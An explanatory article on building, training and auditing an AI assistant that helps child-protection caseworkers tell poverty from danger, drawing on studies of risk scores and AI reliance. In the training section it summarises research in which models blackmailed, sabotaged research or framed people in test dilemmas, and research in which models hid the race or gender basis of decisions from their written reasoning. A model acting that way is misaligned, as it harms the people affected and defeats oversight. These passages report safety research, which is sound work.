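| Four reports of dirty clothes, none substantiated | Investigate a "pattern of neglect" | Offer clothes and somewhere to wash them | Yes |
| Three missed appointments; the family has no car and no bus fare | Record that the mother refuses to engage | Arrange transport | Yes |
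| A bruise on a baby that nobody can explain | Medical examination and investigation | No change | No |
| A child's account of sexual abuse | Investigation and protection from the alleged abuser | No change | No |
| An infant alone in a flat | Get an adult there now | No change | No |

A warning about repeated reports should cover only how many there were, not what any caller described.

Missed appointments are harder to handle when the child is ill. If a girl with diabetes has missed three clinic visits, she needs to see a doctor today whether her family lacked bus fare or forgot, so the assistant shouldn't put a warning ahead of that. But the test applies to each action separately, and the reason for the missed visits does affect what the caseworker should write about the mother, so the assistant should give the warning before the caseworker records a refusal.

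Poverty can also contribute to an injury. A child may well have fallen on a stair that the landlord never repaired. A doctor still has to examine the child and somebody still has to ask what happened, so the assistant should report the broken stair as a fact to check, not as a reason to worry less. Sometimes the law requires an investigation. Allegheny, for example, must investigate calls about bodily injury or sexual abuse.

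### Putting numbers on the choice

Some warnings pass this test but would hardly ever change what a caseworker does. The assistant should warn only if the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

> p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the warning corrects a wrong decision, L is the loss that the correction prevents, and c is the harm the warning does by taking up attention and giving false reassurance.

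Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless investigation does 600 points of harm (L), counting the family's distress and the agency's wasted time. In 25% of cases like this one, the caseworker is about to investigate a family whose only problem is hardship, and a fifth of those caseworkers would decide not to investigate after reading the warning. The chance that the warning prevents a needless investigation (p) is then 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%, so the expected harm it prevents (p × L) is 30 points. If giving the warning does 5 points of harm (c), the assistant should warn, because 30 is greater than 5.

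Now suppose the families and the wording are the same, but the agency has been putting the warning on every file, so caseworkers have learned to skip it. Only one in 50 of those about to make the mistake changes course. That lowers p to 0.5% and p × L to 3, which is less than 5, so the assistant should not give the warning.

False reassurance can reverse the result even when caseworkers read every word. The cost has two parts:

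> c = attention + (chance of false reassurance × loss when it happens)

Suppose reading the warning counts as 1 point of harm and leaving a child in real danger counts as 10,000. If the warning causes someone to leave a child in danger in one case in 2,500, that risk adds 4 points, which gives the c of 5 used above. If it does so in one case in 250, the risk adds 40 points and c becomes 41. That exceeds the benefit, which is still 30, so the assistant should not give the warning. In this example a missed danger is nearly 17 times as bad as a needless investigation, so the warning has to prevent at least 17 needless investigations for every danger it causes someone to miss.

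No published study appears to have measured p or c for a casework assistant, and any points an agency assigned to a child's safety would be open to dispute. The formula is more useful for showing that an agency would have to find out how often a warning changes a decision and how often the change is a mistake. Research on how workers use scores, chatbots and medical alerts offers rough guidance on both.

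### What workers notice for themselves

A warning helps only if the caseworker would otherwise miss the problem. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the technical fault in Allegheny's tool to examine how often screeners notice such problems on their own. Between August 2016 and December 2017, the fault often replaced details of a family's history with zeros, so the score screeners saw was sometimes too low or too high. At that time the tool marked the highest-scoring reports as "mandatory", much as the High-Risk Protocol did later.

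Screeners sent for investigation 66% of all reports marked mandatory, and still sent 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They did much better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The few high-risk reports whose scores were more than 12 points too low were as likely to be investigated as those with the right score.

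Below the top of the scale, screeners showed no clear sign of discounting scores that were too high. This modestly supports warnings, because it suggests that workers need more help with exaggerated signals than with understated ones. But De-Arteaga and colleagues judged each score against what the model would have produced with the right data. A score can be correct by that standard and still be high because a family is poor, and their study can't show whether screeners recognise when this happens.

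*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) helps explain how screeners catch errors. It draws on about 37 hours of observations and interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors in Allegheny. In one case, a father's record seemed to have raised the score, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Other screeners recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents keep reporting each other. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and the workers chose to investigate.

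An assistant that reads only the file will often lack the same facts, so its warning should normally lead to a question the caseworker can answer. It also needs to describe the tool correctly. Some workers believed that welfare records raised the score, although the county had removed them from the tool in 2018. According to Kawakami and colleagues, a record of substance abuse slightly raises a family's score, but a record of a neurotic disorder slightly lowers it. An assistant that wrote "this score is high because the mother had counselling" might therefore have the effect backwards.

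Some workers already doubt a score but follow it anyway. Allegheny's analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the tool, and some screeners and supervisors admitted that these meetings led them to go against their own judgement. As one put it, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". A warning would do little for these workers because they already know the information it would contain.

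### Advice that workers follow too readily

Workers in Douglas County, Colorado, seem to have had the opposite habit of discounting risk scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports. For a random share of the reports, the team looked up a risk score after discussing the case. The score changed only two decisions, both towards more action. When it differed from the team's view, workers usually gave reasons to discount it, often that the tool relied on old history or had no information about the current report.

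One team turned away a report of suspected neglect that had a score of 19. A worker reasoned that the child wasn't malnourished and did get soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces". That decision may have been right, but it shows how easily workers can find reasons to dismiss a high score. A stock sentence about scores reflecting poverty would give them another reason in every case, including the dangerous ones. That could lead to errors like the one in the Victorian court report, which presented a sign of sexual abuse as a strength.

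An assistant's sentences may also persuade people more than a number does. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles took a test of 45 difficult questions about food assistance. Some saw only the questions, while others also saw a chatbot's suggested answers. The researchers controlled how many of these suggestions were wrong. On questions where the chatbot was sometimes wrong, caseworkers without suggestions got 38% right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it to about 19%. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75% to 30%. Many caseworkers must therefore have given up answers they would have got right alone.

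The caseworkers could also barely tell how good their chatbot was, as the correlation between its real accuracy and their opinion of it was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and they agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones. The test was multiple choice and covered rules that many of them did not know well, so they may be harder to mislead about a family they have met. Still, in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India followed 85% of a chatbot's correct advice and 59% of its incorrect advice, even though the right answer was fairly clear.

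Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) finds that on child-abuse hotlines, newer screeners' decisions track the risk score more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without it. A new caseworker is therefore probably more likely to act on a warning, so it matters more whether the warning is good.

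### How many warnings are too many

Hospitals and clinics have much more experience with automatic warnings than child-protection agencies, and most of it is discouraging. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians can override more than 90% of alerts about medicines. Clinicians who see many false alarms get into the habit of dismissing alerts, and then miss the ones that matter. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large hospital whose system produced 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria. This cut alerts by 75%, and staff accepted more of those that remained.

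Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the cause of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received more than a million reminders about things like vaccinations and tests. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. If that rate held, three more reminders per visit would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

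The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. Clinicians also did not gradually lose interest in the six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues followed over time, although an earlier study they cite did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The effect of the risk score that Haim and Vaithianathan studied also faded. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians rather than running an experiment, and a vaccination reminder is much simpler than a doubt about a family. But the findings on volume and repetition are plausible enough to act on. An assistant should give a warning once for each decision it affects, and should not repeat it each time someone opens the file.

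### Wording and placement

General disclaimers probably do very little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. A warning that "Risk scores may reflect socio-economic bias" has the same weakness, because it is true of nearly every file and gives the caseworker nothing to act on.

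A useful warning names the signal, gives the fact in this file that makes hardship a plausible explanation, and asks a question. It should also mention anything that still needs attention if hardship turns out to be the whole explanation. For the missed appointments, the assistant could write:

> The clinic's letter of 4 March describes three missed appointments as "refusal to engage". On 11 March the mother told the school nurse that she had no bus fare. Before you record a refusal, could you ask her whether transport would solve the problem? Nobody has weighed the baby since January, so the baby needs an appointment this week in any case.

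The last sentence of the note guards against false reassurance, because a caseworker who accepts the explanation about bus fare still knows that the baby needs to be seen. The assistant also expresses doubt about the word "refusal", not about the family. If the note had ended with "this appears to be a case of poverty rather than neglect", the assistant would have drawn a conclusion about the whole home from a single explanation about bus fare.

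The dates and documents matter more than a long argument. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested different kinds of answers on 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, but participants who saw sources relied less on the wrong ones. Gosciak and colleagues also suggest quoting policy documents word for word so that caseworkers can check an answer, but they note that this depends on caseworkers having the time and motivation to look.

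Caseworkers may have very little time. The Colorado teams that Eiermann and colleagues recorded spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, with less than three minutes of discussion before any score appeared. A warning should therefore take a few seconds to read. The assistant should place it directly after the signal it concerns and below any information about immediate danger. It should also give the warning before the caseworker has settled on a decision, because the Colorado workers who saw a score after their discussion mostly defended the view they already held. However, the timing was not randomly assigned, so seeing the score earlier might not have changed more decisions.

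The other Colorado trial hints at which cases to choose. Grimon and Mills found that the benefits of their tool were concentrated in the more complex reports, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. A caseworker who asks whether a report shows neglect or just poverty is probably more open to a warning than one who only wants the spelling checked.

When the assistant drafts a document, it should put the warning in a separate note to the caseworker. Otherwise, a sentence such as "this may reflect poverty" could end up in a court report, where a judge might mistake it for the agency's finding.

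### When the caseworker disagrees

The caseworker often knows something that isn't in the file. If she replies that she drove the mother to the last appointment herself and the mother would not go in, the bus fare no longer explains much about the missed appointments. The assistant should drop the warning and offer to add the new fact to the record with its date and source.

If the caseworker disagrees without giving a reason, the assistant can say once what would settle the question, then do the work as asked. It shouldn't reword the warning and include it in the next draft. A new fact, such as a letter showing that the clinic had the wrong address, would justify raising the matter again.

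Caseworkers should also be able to disagree with a warning easily. The designers of Allegheny's tool meant the written reasons for an override to prompt reflection, but workers told Kawakami and colleagues that writing them was tedious and that they sometimes went along with the score to avoid the extra work. One line in the record, such as "Caseworker has seen the mother decline transport", would be enough for most warnings.

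The assistant should not omit facts because a caseworker asks it to. Suppose the caseworker on version B writes, "She's just poor, leave out the bit about nights." Omitting it would hide a danger from everyone who reads the document later, so the assistant should keep it in the draft, tell the caseworker, and point to the agency's procedure for children who are alone. If the caseworker has confirmed that an aunt now stays overnight, the draft should include both the original report and the new arrangement. If the caseworker still won't act on an immediate danger, the case should go to a supervisor that day. The agency has to set up this way of referring cases in advance and tell staff about it, so that caseworkers don't find out later that the assistant has been reporting on them.

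### Patterns for a supervisor

Some misleading signals have causes outside the family. A clinic may offer appointments only when no buses run, or a benefits office may keep posting letters to old addresses and record the lack of reply as non-cooperation. If 40 families a year miss appointments at that clinic, 40 separate warnings would add up to 200 points of lost attention and false reassurance, at the earlier rate of 5 per warning, and the clinic's hours would stay the same. A supervisor could instead ring the clinic about changing its hours.

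The assistant, or whoever reviews its warnings, should refer a pattern to a supervisor when the same signal has misled caseworkers about several unrelated families and no single caseworker can remove the cause. The referral should include the cases that don't fit the pattern. "The school made 30 reports about clothing last year; caseworkers found no danger in 26 and a child who needed protection in the other four" is much more useful than "the school over-reports poor families". An assistant that sees one file at a time can't produce this count, so the agency would have to log warnings and what caseworkers later found.

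The assistant should usually leave the pattern out of an individual family's file. A caseworker who reads that a school's reports are mostly about poverty may take its next report less seriously, even if that report is about a burn. The 26 earlier families provide no evidence about how this child got hurt. The assistant should still include facts that bear directly on the family, such as the clinic's hours in the week when the mother missed her appointment.

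Someone has to be responsible for the problem once it has been passed on. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study differed widely on who is responsible for oversight. An agency should name the person responsible before it starts using an assistant, and that person should reply to staff who raise problems. Workers in Allegheny could send comments about the tool to the people who maintained it, but some gave up because the replies mostly explained why the score had been right.

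## Training an assistant to behave this way

An agency can put its rules for answers and warnings into a prompt, the instructions a model receives with each case. It can also train the model itself, so that good behaviour depends less on the prompt. Nobody appears to have published a study on training a model to distinguish hardship from harm in case files. The closest evidence comes from hiring, medicine, unemployment claims and general safety training.

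### A specification with reasons

Training starts with a written specification of what a good answer contains. The six steps for building an answer and the test for warnings could make up most of it, and it has to fit the AI provider's own rules. The main choice is how much to explain. "Mention that risk scores may reflect poverty" is short and easy to check, but a model can satisfy it by pasting one sentence into every answer. An entry that includes its reason is more useful in cases nobody foresaw:

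> If a small child is alone at night, the assistant should say so first, whatever the family earns. A fire is just as dangerous if the mother couldn't afford a babysitter, though her reason for being out helps the caseworker choose a remedy.

Experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that training works much better when the example answers include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the answers in the examples also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. This is a good argument for putting reasons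 into the example answers as well as the specification, although casework is very different from these dilemmas.

### Cases in sets of four

The model then needs example cases. A matched pair such as versions A and B changes one fact. A set of four changes two, so that hardship and harm evidence appear in every combination:

| | An adult neighbour sleeps in the home | The two children are alone |
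|---|---|---|
| Power cut off, no money for the bill | Version A: confirm the neighbour's nights; offer help with the bill | Version B: get an adult there tonight; then help with the bill and childcare |
| Bills paid, comfortable income | Version C: confirm the neighbour's nights | Version D: get an adult there tonight |

The urgent part of the answer should be the same in B and D, and the offer of help with the bill should be the same in A and B.

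If an agency trained a model only on versions B and C, the rule "poor families are dangerous and others are safe" would be right every time. If it used only A and D, the opposite rule would be right every time. With equal numbers of all four, either rule is right half the time, and the model can do better only by using the fact about who sleeps in the home.

Hunger is hard to place in this table because it is evidence of both hardship and harm. The first training sets should leave it out. Later sets can compare a hungry child whose parents have no money with one whose parents have a full fridge.

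The sets shouldn't make up all the training data, because half the cases in them contain a danger and the model might start to find dangers everywhere. The agency can mix in plenty of ordinary work, such as correcting the spelling in a letter, as long as hardship is no more common in the dangerous files than in the rest. The sets also need to differ from one another. If the danger is always a child alone at night, the model may just learn to look for night shifts. Another set could pair an altered payslip with an honest mistake, for claimants with and without debts. The decisive fact should sometimes come in the first line and sometimes in half a sentence on page 30.

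Each set should also include versions that leave out the decisive fact. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built cases like this from Colorado's unemployment insurance rules. They gave four leading AI systems the relevant law and official guidance but withheld a fact the law required, so the right answer was that nobody could decide yet. On average, the systems gave that answer only 15% of the time and otherwise ruled on the claim. If the nine-year-old's file doesn't record who sleeps in the home, the example answer should show the assistant asking.

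### Where the correct answers come from

Every training case needs an example answer, and an agency's past decisions are a bad source of these answers, even though they seem readily available. Suppose an agency investigated 60% of poor families and 30% of better-off ones after reports that described the same facts. A model trained to reproduce those decisions would learn to recommend investigation twice as often for poor families, and it would look accurate when the agency checked it against past records.

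*Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) cites a commercial healthcare algorithm, used for millions of patients, that showed racial bias because it predicted what patients would cost rather than how ill they were. Like costs, removals and benefit stops record what an institution did.

Past decisions also depend on information that isn't in the file. If a caseworker closed a case because of what the child's aunt told her by phone, but didn't note the call in the file, a model trained on the file would learn to close similar cases without such a call.

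Invented cases avoid most of this because the writer decides whether the children are alone. The correct answer then follows from the facts and the specification. For a benefit discrepancy, the writer can calculate the answer. Afane and colleagues took a similar approach, based on the guidance Colorado uses to teach its staff when they have enough information to decide. Invented cases also keep real families' private information out of a model that might later repeat it. But they tend to be tidier than real files, so caseworkers should read them and add the contradictions, gaps and bad handwriting.

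A strong model can draft the answers. Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions while it wrote answers, then removed the instructions before training, so the trained model had to learn the behaviour without them. For another dataset, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of tests with this rewriting and 19% without it. An agency with little staff time should therefore use it to correct answers rather than produce more.

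### Choosing raters and using their disagreements

People then have to judge which answers are good. Caseworkers are the obvious choice, since they know which questions they could ask today and whether a suggested service has a six-month waiting list. But they may share their agency's habits. Workers like those in the Canadian experiment, who recommended a safety plan more often when they knew a mother was Black and poor, could teach a model the same tendency.

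Supervisors have seen more cases go wrong, so they are good at spotting a missed danger but perhaps too cautious. Parents who have been through an investigation will notice when "declined services" means that a parent missed a class held during working hours. These parents may also lean towards leniency, so the panel should include some adults who were neglected as children and got no help. The agency should pay its raters, and it shouldn't recruit parents with open cases, who would hardly feel free to criticise the people deciding about their children.

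Each rater should see only one version from a set. A rater who reads A and C side by side will realise that only the family's money has changed, and may adjust the ratings to look fair. If A and C go to different raters, the agency can find out whether its panel prefers harsher wording for the poor family.

A majority vote, the simplest way to handle disagreement among raters, discards most of what they know. Suppose a panel has seven caseworkers, one supervisor and two parents. The caseworkers and supervisor like an answer that calls the mother "hard to engage", and both parents object. The 8 to 2 result mostly reflects whom the agency invited.

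It is better to ask why the raters disagree. If they understood the file differently, someone can check it. A rater who points to a danger that everyone else missed may be right even if outvoted nine to one. If the specification is vague, for example about when to mention old reports, the agency should rewrite that entry and ask the panel again.

Other disagreements are about values, such as how much distress to a family is acceptable to rule out a small risk. Rating more answers won't resolve these. The agency's leaders can take a position and put it in the specification, or the example answer can give both options and leave the choice to the caseworker. The agency shouldn't record a 6 to 4 split as if all ten raters had agreed.

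### Fine-tuning and preference training

In fine-tuning, the model processes a case followed by the example answer. For each word of the answer, the training program checks the probability the model assigned to that word, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise it. After enough examples, the model's own answers come to resemble the example answers.

Preference training uses two answers to the same case and a record of which one the raters preferred. Developers often begin by training a separate scoring model on these choices. They fit its scores so that

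> chance that raters prefer answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

If two answers have equal scores, the chance that answer 1 is preferred is 50%, and if answer 1 is two points ahead, the chance is 88%. The developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly, while limiting how much this training changes its behavior. Some newer methods skip the scoring model and train the assistant directly on the pairs of answers.

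Fine-tuning is simpler and a sensible place to start. Preference training is useful for correcting particular mistakes because it includes examples of what not to write. But a scoring model learns any pattern that goes with the raters' choices, including patterns they didn't mean to reward. If the rejected answers are all cold and accusing, it may learn to reward kindness, and a kind answer to version B could leave a toddler alone. The two bad answers given earlier are a good start because one is harsh and the other is warm, so tone alone doesn't separate good from bad. For the same reason, the agency should keep the answers similar in length.

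A general-purpose scoring model is unlikely to be good enough. Kutasov and colleagues tried using Anthropic's own to select training examples, and it worked worse than asking a language model whether the assistant had behaved well. They think the scoring model was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looked like in the dilemmas they used. Such a model would probably not be much better at judging how an assistant should treat an unpaid electricity bill.

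The training can require little data and computing time. *DART* (2026) reports a pipeline that taught a small model, Llama 3 8B, to recognise when a difference between social groups matters to a question. Training used 4,800 examples and took about four hours on one graphics processor, and accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. Gains in accuracy could come with more harmful explanations, a side effect the paper calls "harm drift", so the researchers had to find those explanations and train the model on better ones. A casework assistant could similarly be right that the children in version B are alone, but then add a remark about "parents like this".

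### What a prompt can and cannot do

Writing a prompt takes much less work than any of this, and Bhansali and colleagues tested how well one works. They wrote two short epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment, each in two versions with identical medical facts. The patient was a well-off man in one version, such as a banker from Texas, and a poor woman in the other, such as an undocumented migrant from Mexico in dirty clothes. Six models answered each version ten times with an extra instruction to consider the answer "after all irrelevant facts are removed" and ten times without it, for 480 responses in all.

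| Correct answers | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after | Treatment, before | Treatment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-status patient | 58% | 68% | 63% | 67% |
| Low-status patient | 13% | 42% | 38% | 58% |
| Gap in percentage points | 45 | 27 | 25 | 8 |
| Both patients together | 36% | 55% | 51% | 63% |

(Bhansali and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding.) This is a large average improvement for one sentence, but results differed widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro, which had diagnosed none of the poor patients correctly, now diagnosed every patient correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 30% to 0% for the poor patient and stayed at 100% for the rich one. An agency that copied the prompt without testing it on its own model could therefore make things worse.

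The study also can't show how much of the gap was due to poverty, because the patients differed in sex and origin too. With only two cases, anything unusual about either one would affect half the data.

"Ignore irrelevant facts" is a reasonable instruction for a diagnosis, since dirty clothes don't cause epilepsy. It is less suitable even for the treatment case, in which a patient has had a seizure although she says she takes her pills. She is unemployed, so a doctor might ask whether she can afford them. In casework, hardship is often what the caseworker can fix. A model that ignored the power cut in version A would judge the mother more fairly but leave the family without electricity. The instruction covers only irrelevant facts, but it leaves the model with the hard part, which is working out which facts are relevant. The instruction should say more precisely that hardship is not proof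 of harm but is a reason to offer help.

General instructions to be unbiased have a similar problem. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced 16,000 questions, half of which required a model to treat two groups differently. One of these asked which a shop with a no-hats rule might forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. Standard anti-bias prompts made three of the larger models of 2024 worse at nearly every kind of question where the difference mattered. Some models correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation, but answered that they weren't when the prompt asked for fairness. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

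Prompts that break the task into steps do better. Afane and colleagues found that urging the systems to hold back when facts were missing made them hold back on clear cases too. When the researchers required a checklist of missing information before any ruling, overall accuracy reached 89%. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a group difference mattered before answering the question. This method was the best of five in 28 of 40 comparisons.

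But the models often took a shortcut at the new first step. A difference mattered in exactly half of the questions, yet Kimi K2.6 answered that it did in 98.9% of one set and 0.05% of another. Correcting the first step didn't always improve the final answer either. If a casework assistant sorts facts into hardship and harm before it writes, someone should check the sorting separately, because the model could end up classifying everything as hardship.

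A stepwise prompt costs little, so an agency should try one first and train the model only to fix what the prompt leaves wrong.

### Whether training carries over to new cases

No training set can include every family, so the assistant has to behave well in cases unlike those it trained on. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved the test results but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The test then stops detecting a problem that is still there.

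Training worked better with a dataset of "difficult advice", in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data improved the test results as much as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment. An agency could try something similar by adding training conversations in which a new caseworker asks why a closed report doesn't prove that nothing happened, or a supervisor wants help explaining to a colleague what is wrong with the phrase "refuses to engage".

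Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results with a different model and different documents. Training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made no substantial difference in realistic tests, and the effects that appeared in closely related settings tended to vanish after later training. So an agency shouldn't assume that training a model on its practice manual will change how the model handles a case file.

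Results are better for narrow, well-defined faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. However, all ten faults already had public tests to train against, and no such test exists for confusing hardship with harm.

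In Anthropic's most recent assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where some training carried over and some didn't. Developers can't yet reliably predict whether a particular kind of training will carry over.

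Training can also help one group and hurt another. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covers 29 models and 177 occupations, and finds that alignment training moved models towards hiring women and Black candidates but away from hiring disabled candidates. Disabled parents already have reason to worry about risk scores that count past treatment, so some of the sets of four should be about them.

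### Editing the model's internal representations

Researchers can also change how a model processes a characteristic without retraining it. As a model reads, it represents each word as a long list of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran models on texts about people of different races and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race. They then edited every activation, v, as the model read a new job application:

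> edited v = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black candidates average 4 and white candidates average 2, the edit moves every candidate's position to 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender.

Prompts against bias had seemed to work in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all four open models the researchers changed, and it worked even when only a college's name hinted at race. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

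These results are impressive, but the method suits characteristics that should make no difference, and poverty should affect which help the assistant suggests. A "poverty direction" would probably also carry information about hunger, cold and eviction, so moving every family to the midpoint could hide their hardship from the model. More selective edits may be possible. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that removing one group of gender features from the small Gemma 2 models reduced bias about professions by 6% without harming the models' ability to recognise gender from names. Nobody appears to have tried this with hardship in case files.

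For now, such a direction might be more useful as a test. A researcher could shift the model's representation of version B along it, so that the family appears richer or poorer to the model, and see whether the description of the danger changes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) finds that models can represent people from different groups as differently capable even when behavioural tests detect no bias, so examining a model's internals can reveal things its answers don't. Both uses require access to those internals, which an agency has only if it runs an open model itself or the provider cooperates.

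### Signs that training has gone wrong

Recited disclaimers are the easiest failure to spot. If a sentence about scores reflecting poverty appears in version C, where nobody is poor, the model has learned to include a warning but not when one is useful. The raters probably rewarded answers for including a warning. The agency can add cases in which the best answer contains no warning and the rejected answer differs only by including one.

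Comparing versions B and D can reveal leniency towards danger in poor homes. If D opens with "This is urgent" and B opens with the mother's long hours, the assistant has given the danger less prominence because of the family's hardship. Sometimes only a phrase differs, and two children described as "alone" in the rich home are "looked after by the nine-year-old" in the poor one. Comparing A with C can reveal the opposite fault, undue harshness towards poor families, as when the poor mother "leaves her children with a neighbour" and the comfortable one "has arranged overnight care".

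Some models behave well only on cases that resemble the training set. Such a model may answer a question about version B correctly, then omit the same fact when a caseworker asks for a one-page summary. It may recognise a power cut as a sign of hardship but miss a pawn ticket. The agency can check for this by keeping all cases of one type, such as missed medical care, out of training and using them in the audit.

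A model may also recite the specification without following it. Kutasov and colleagues raise this risk, although in their experiments the models that remembered the principles best also tended to behave best. An agency can test for it by asking the assistant for the rule about children alone at night and then giving it version B.

The assistant's own explanations don't reliably reveal any of these failures. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and the model never mentioned either in its written reasoning. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Comparing the four answers in a set is more reliable. The agency should repeat the comparison after every round of training, because a correction that makes the assistant firmer in version B can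 easily make it harsher in version A.

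## Auditing the assistant

Comparing answers after each round of training is a useful check, but the people who do it usually wrote the cases, and the model may have learned their habits. An agency also needs an audit with new cases, scoring rules fixed in advance, and an auditor who is free to report a failure. The auditor tests the assistant on matched pairs of files before release, then follows what happens to real families once caseworkers are using it.

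### Testing decisions instead of associations

Asking a model what it associates with poor families is much quicker than testing its advice, but may not reliably show whether that advice is biased. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this shortcut with Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of Santiago's elite. Eight models answered 1,032 prompts each. When they had to divide 100 points between outcomes such as a more or less prestigious university, they gave the high-status outcomes 6 to 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The models also scored applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash associated elite surnames with high status most strongly, yet it scored the two groups almost the same.

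Five of the eight models passed an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a preset limit, in this case a tenth of a standard deviation. Failing to find a difference would be weaker evidence, because it may only mean that there were too few cases. The other three results were borderline or too imprecise. Models with stronger associations were not reliably more biased in their decisions (r = 0.20), though eight models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely.

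The result doesn't show that casework advice is fair, because these applications set out the relevant evidence clearly and a surname is a much weaker clue than an eviction notice. But it is a good reason to test what the assistant writes about a file.

### Building the matched pairs

Closed case files, with names and other identifying details replaced, are the best source for test cases because invented files tend to be too short and too clear. The auditor picks files in which the facts about the child are well established, then writes two versions of each that differ only in the family's finances.

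The edit must not change how safe the child is. Suppose a file about a child who often comes to school late includes the sentence "The family is two months behind with the rent." The other version could read "The family renewed its lease two months ago", which is about as long. Hunger and power cuts are unsuitable for this test because they can harm the child. Two or three caseworkers should read both versions with the money details blacked out and confirm that the child faces the same danger in each.

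A casework audit should vary the signs of hardship, with rent arrears in some files and a pawn ticket or a food parcel in others, so that the assistant's reaction to one sign isn't mistaken for a reaction to hardship in general. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) similarly uses two names for each group of patients, in case a model reacts to one odd name rather than to the group.

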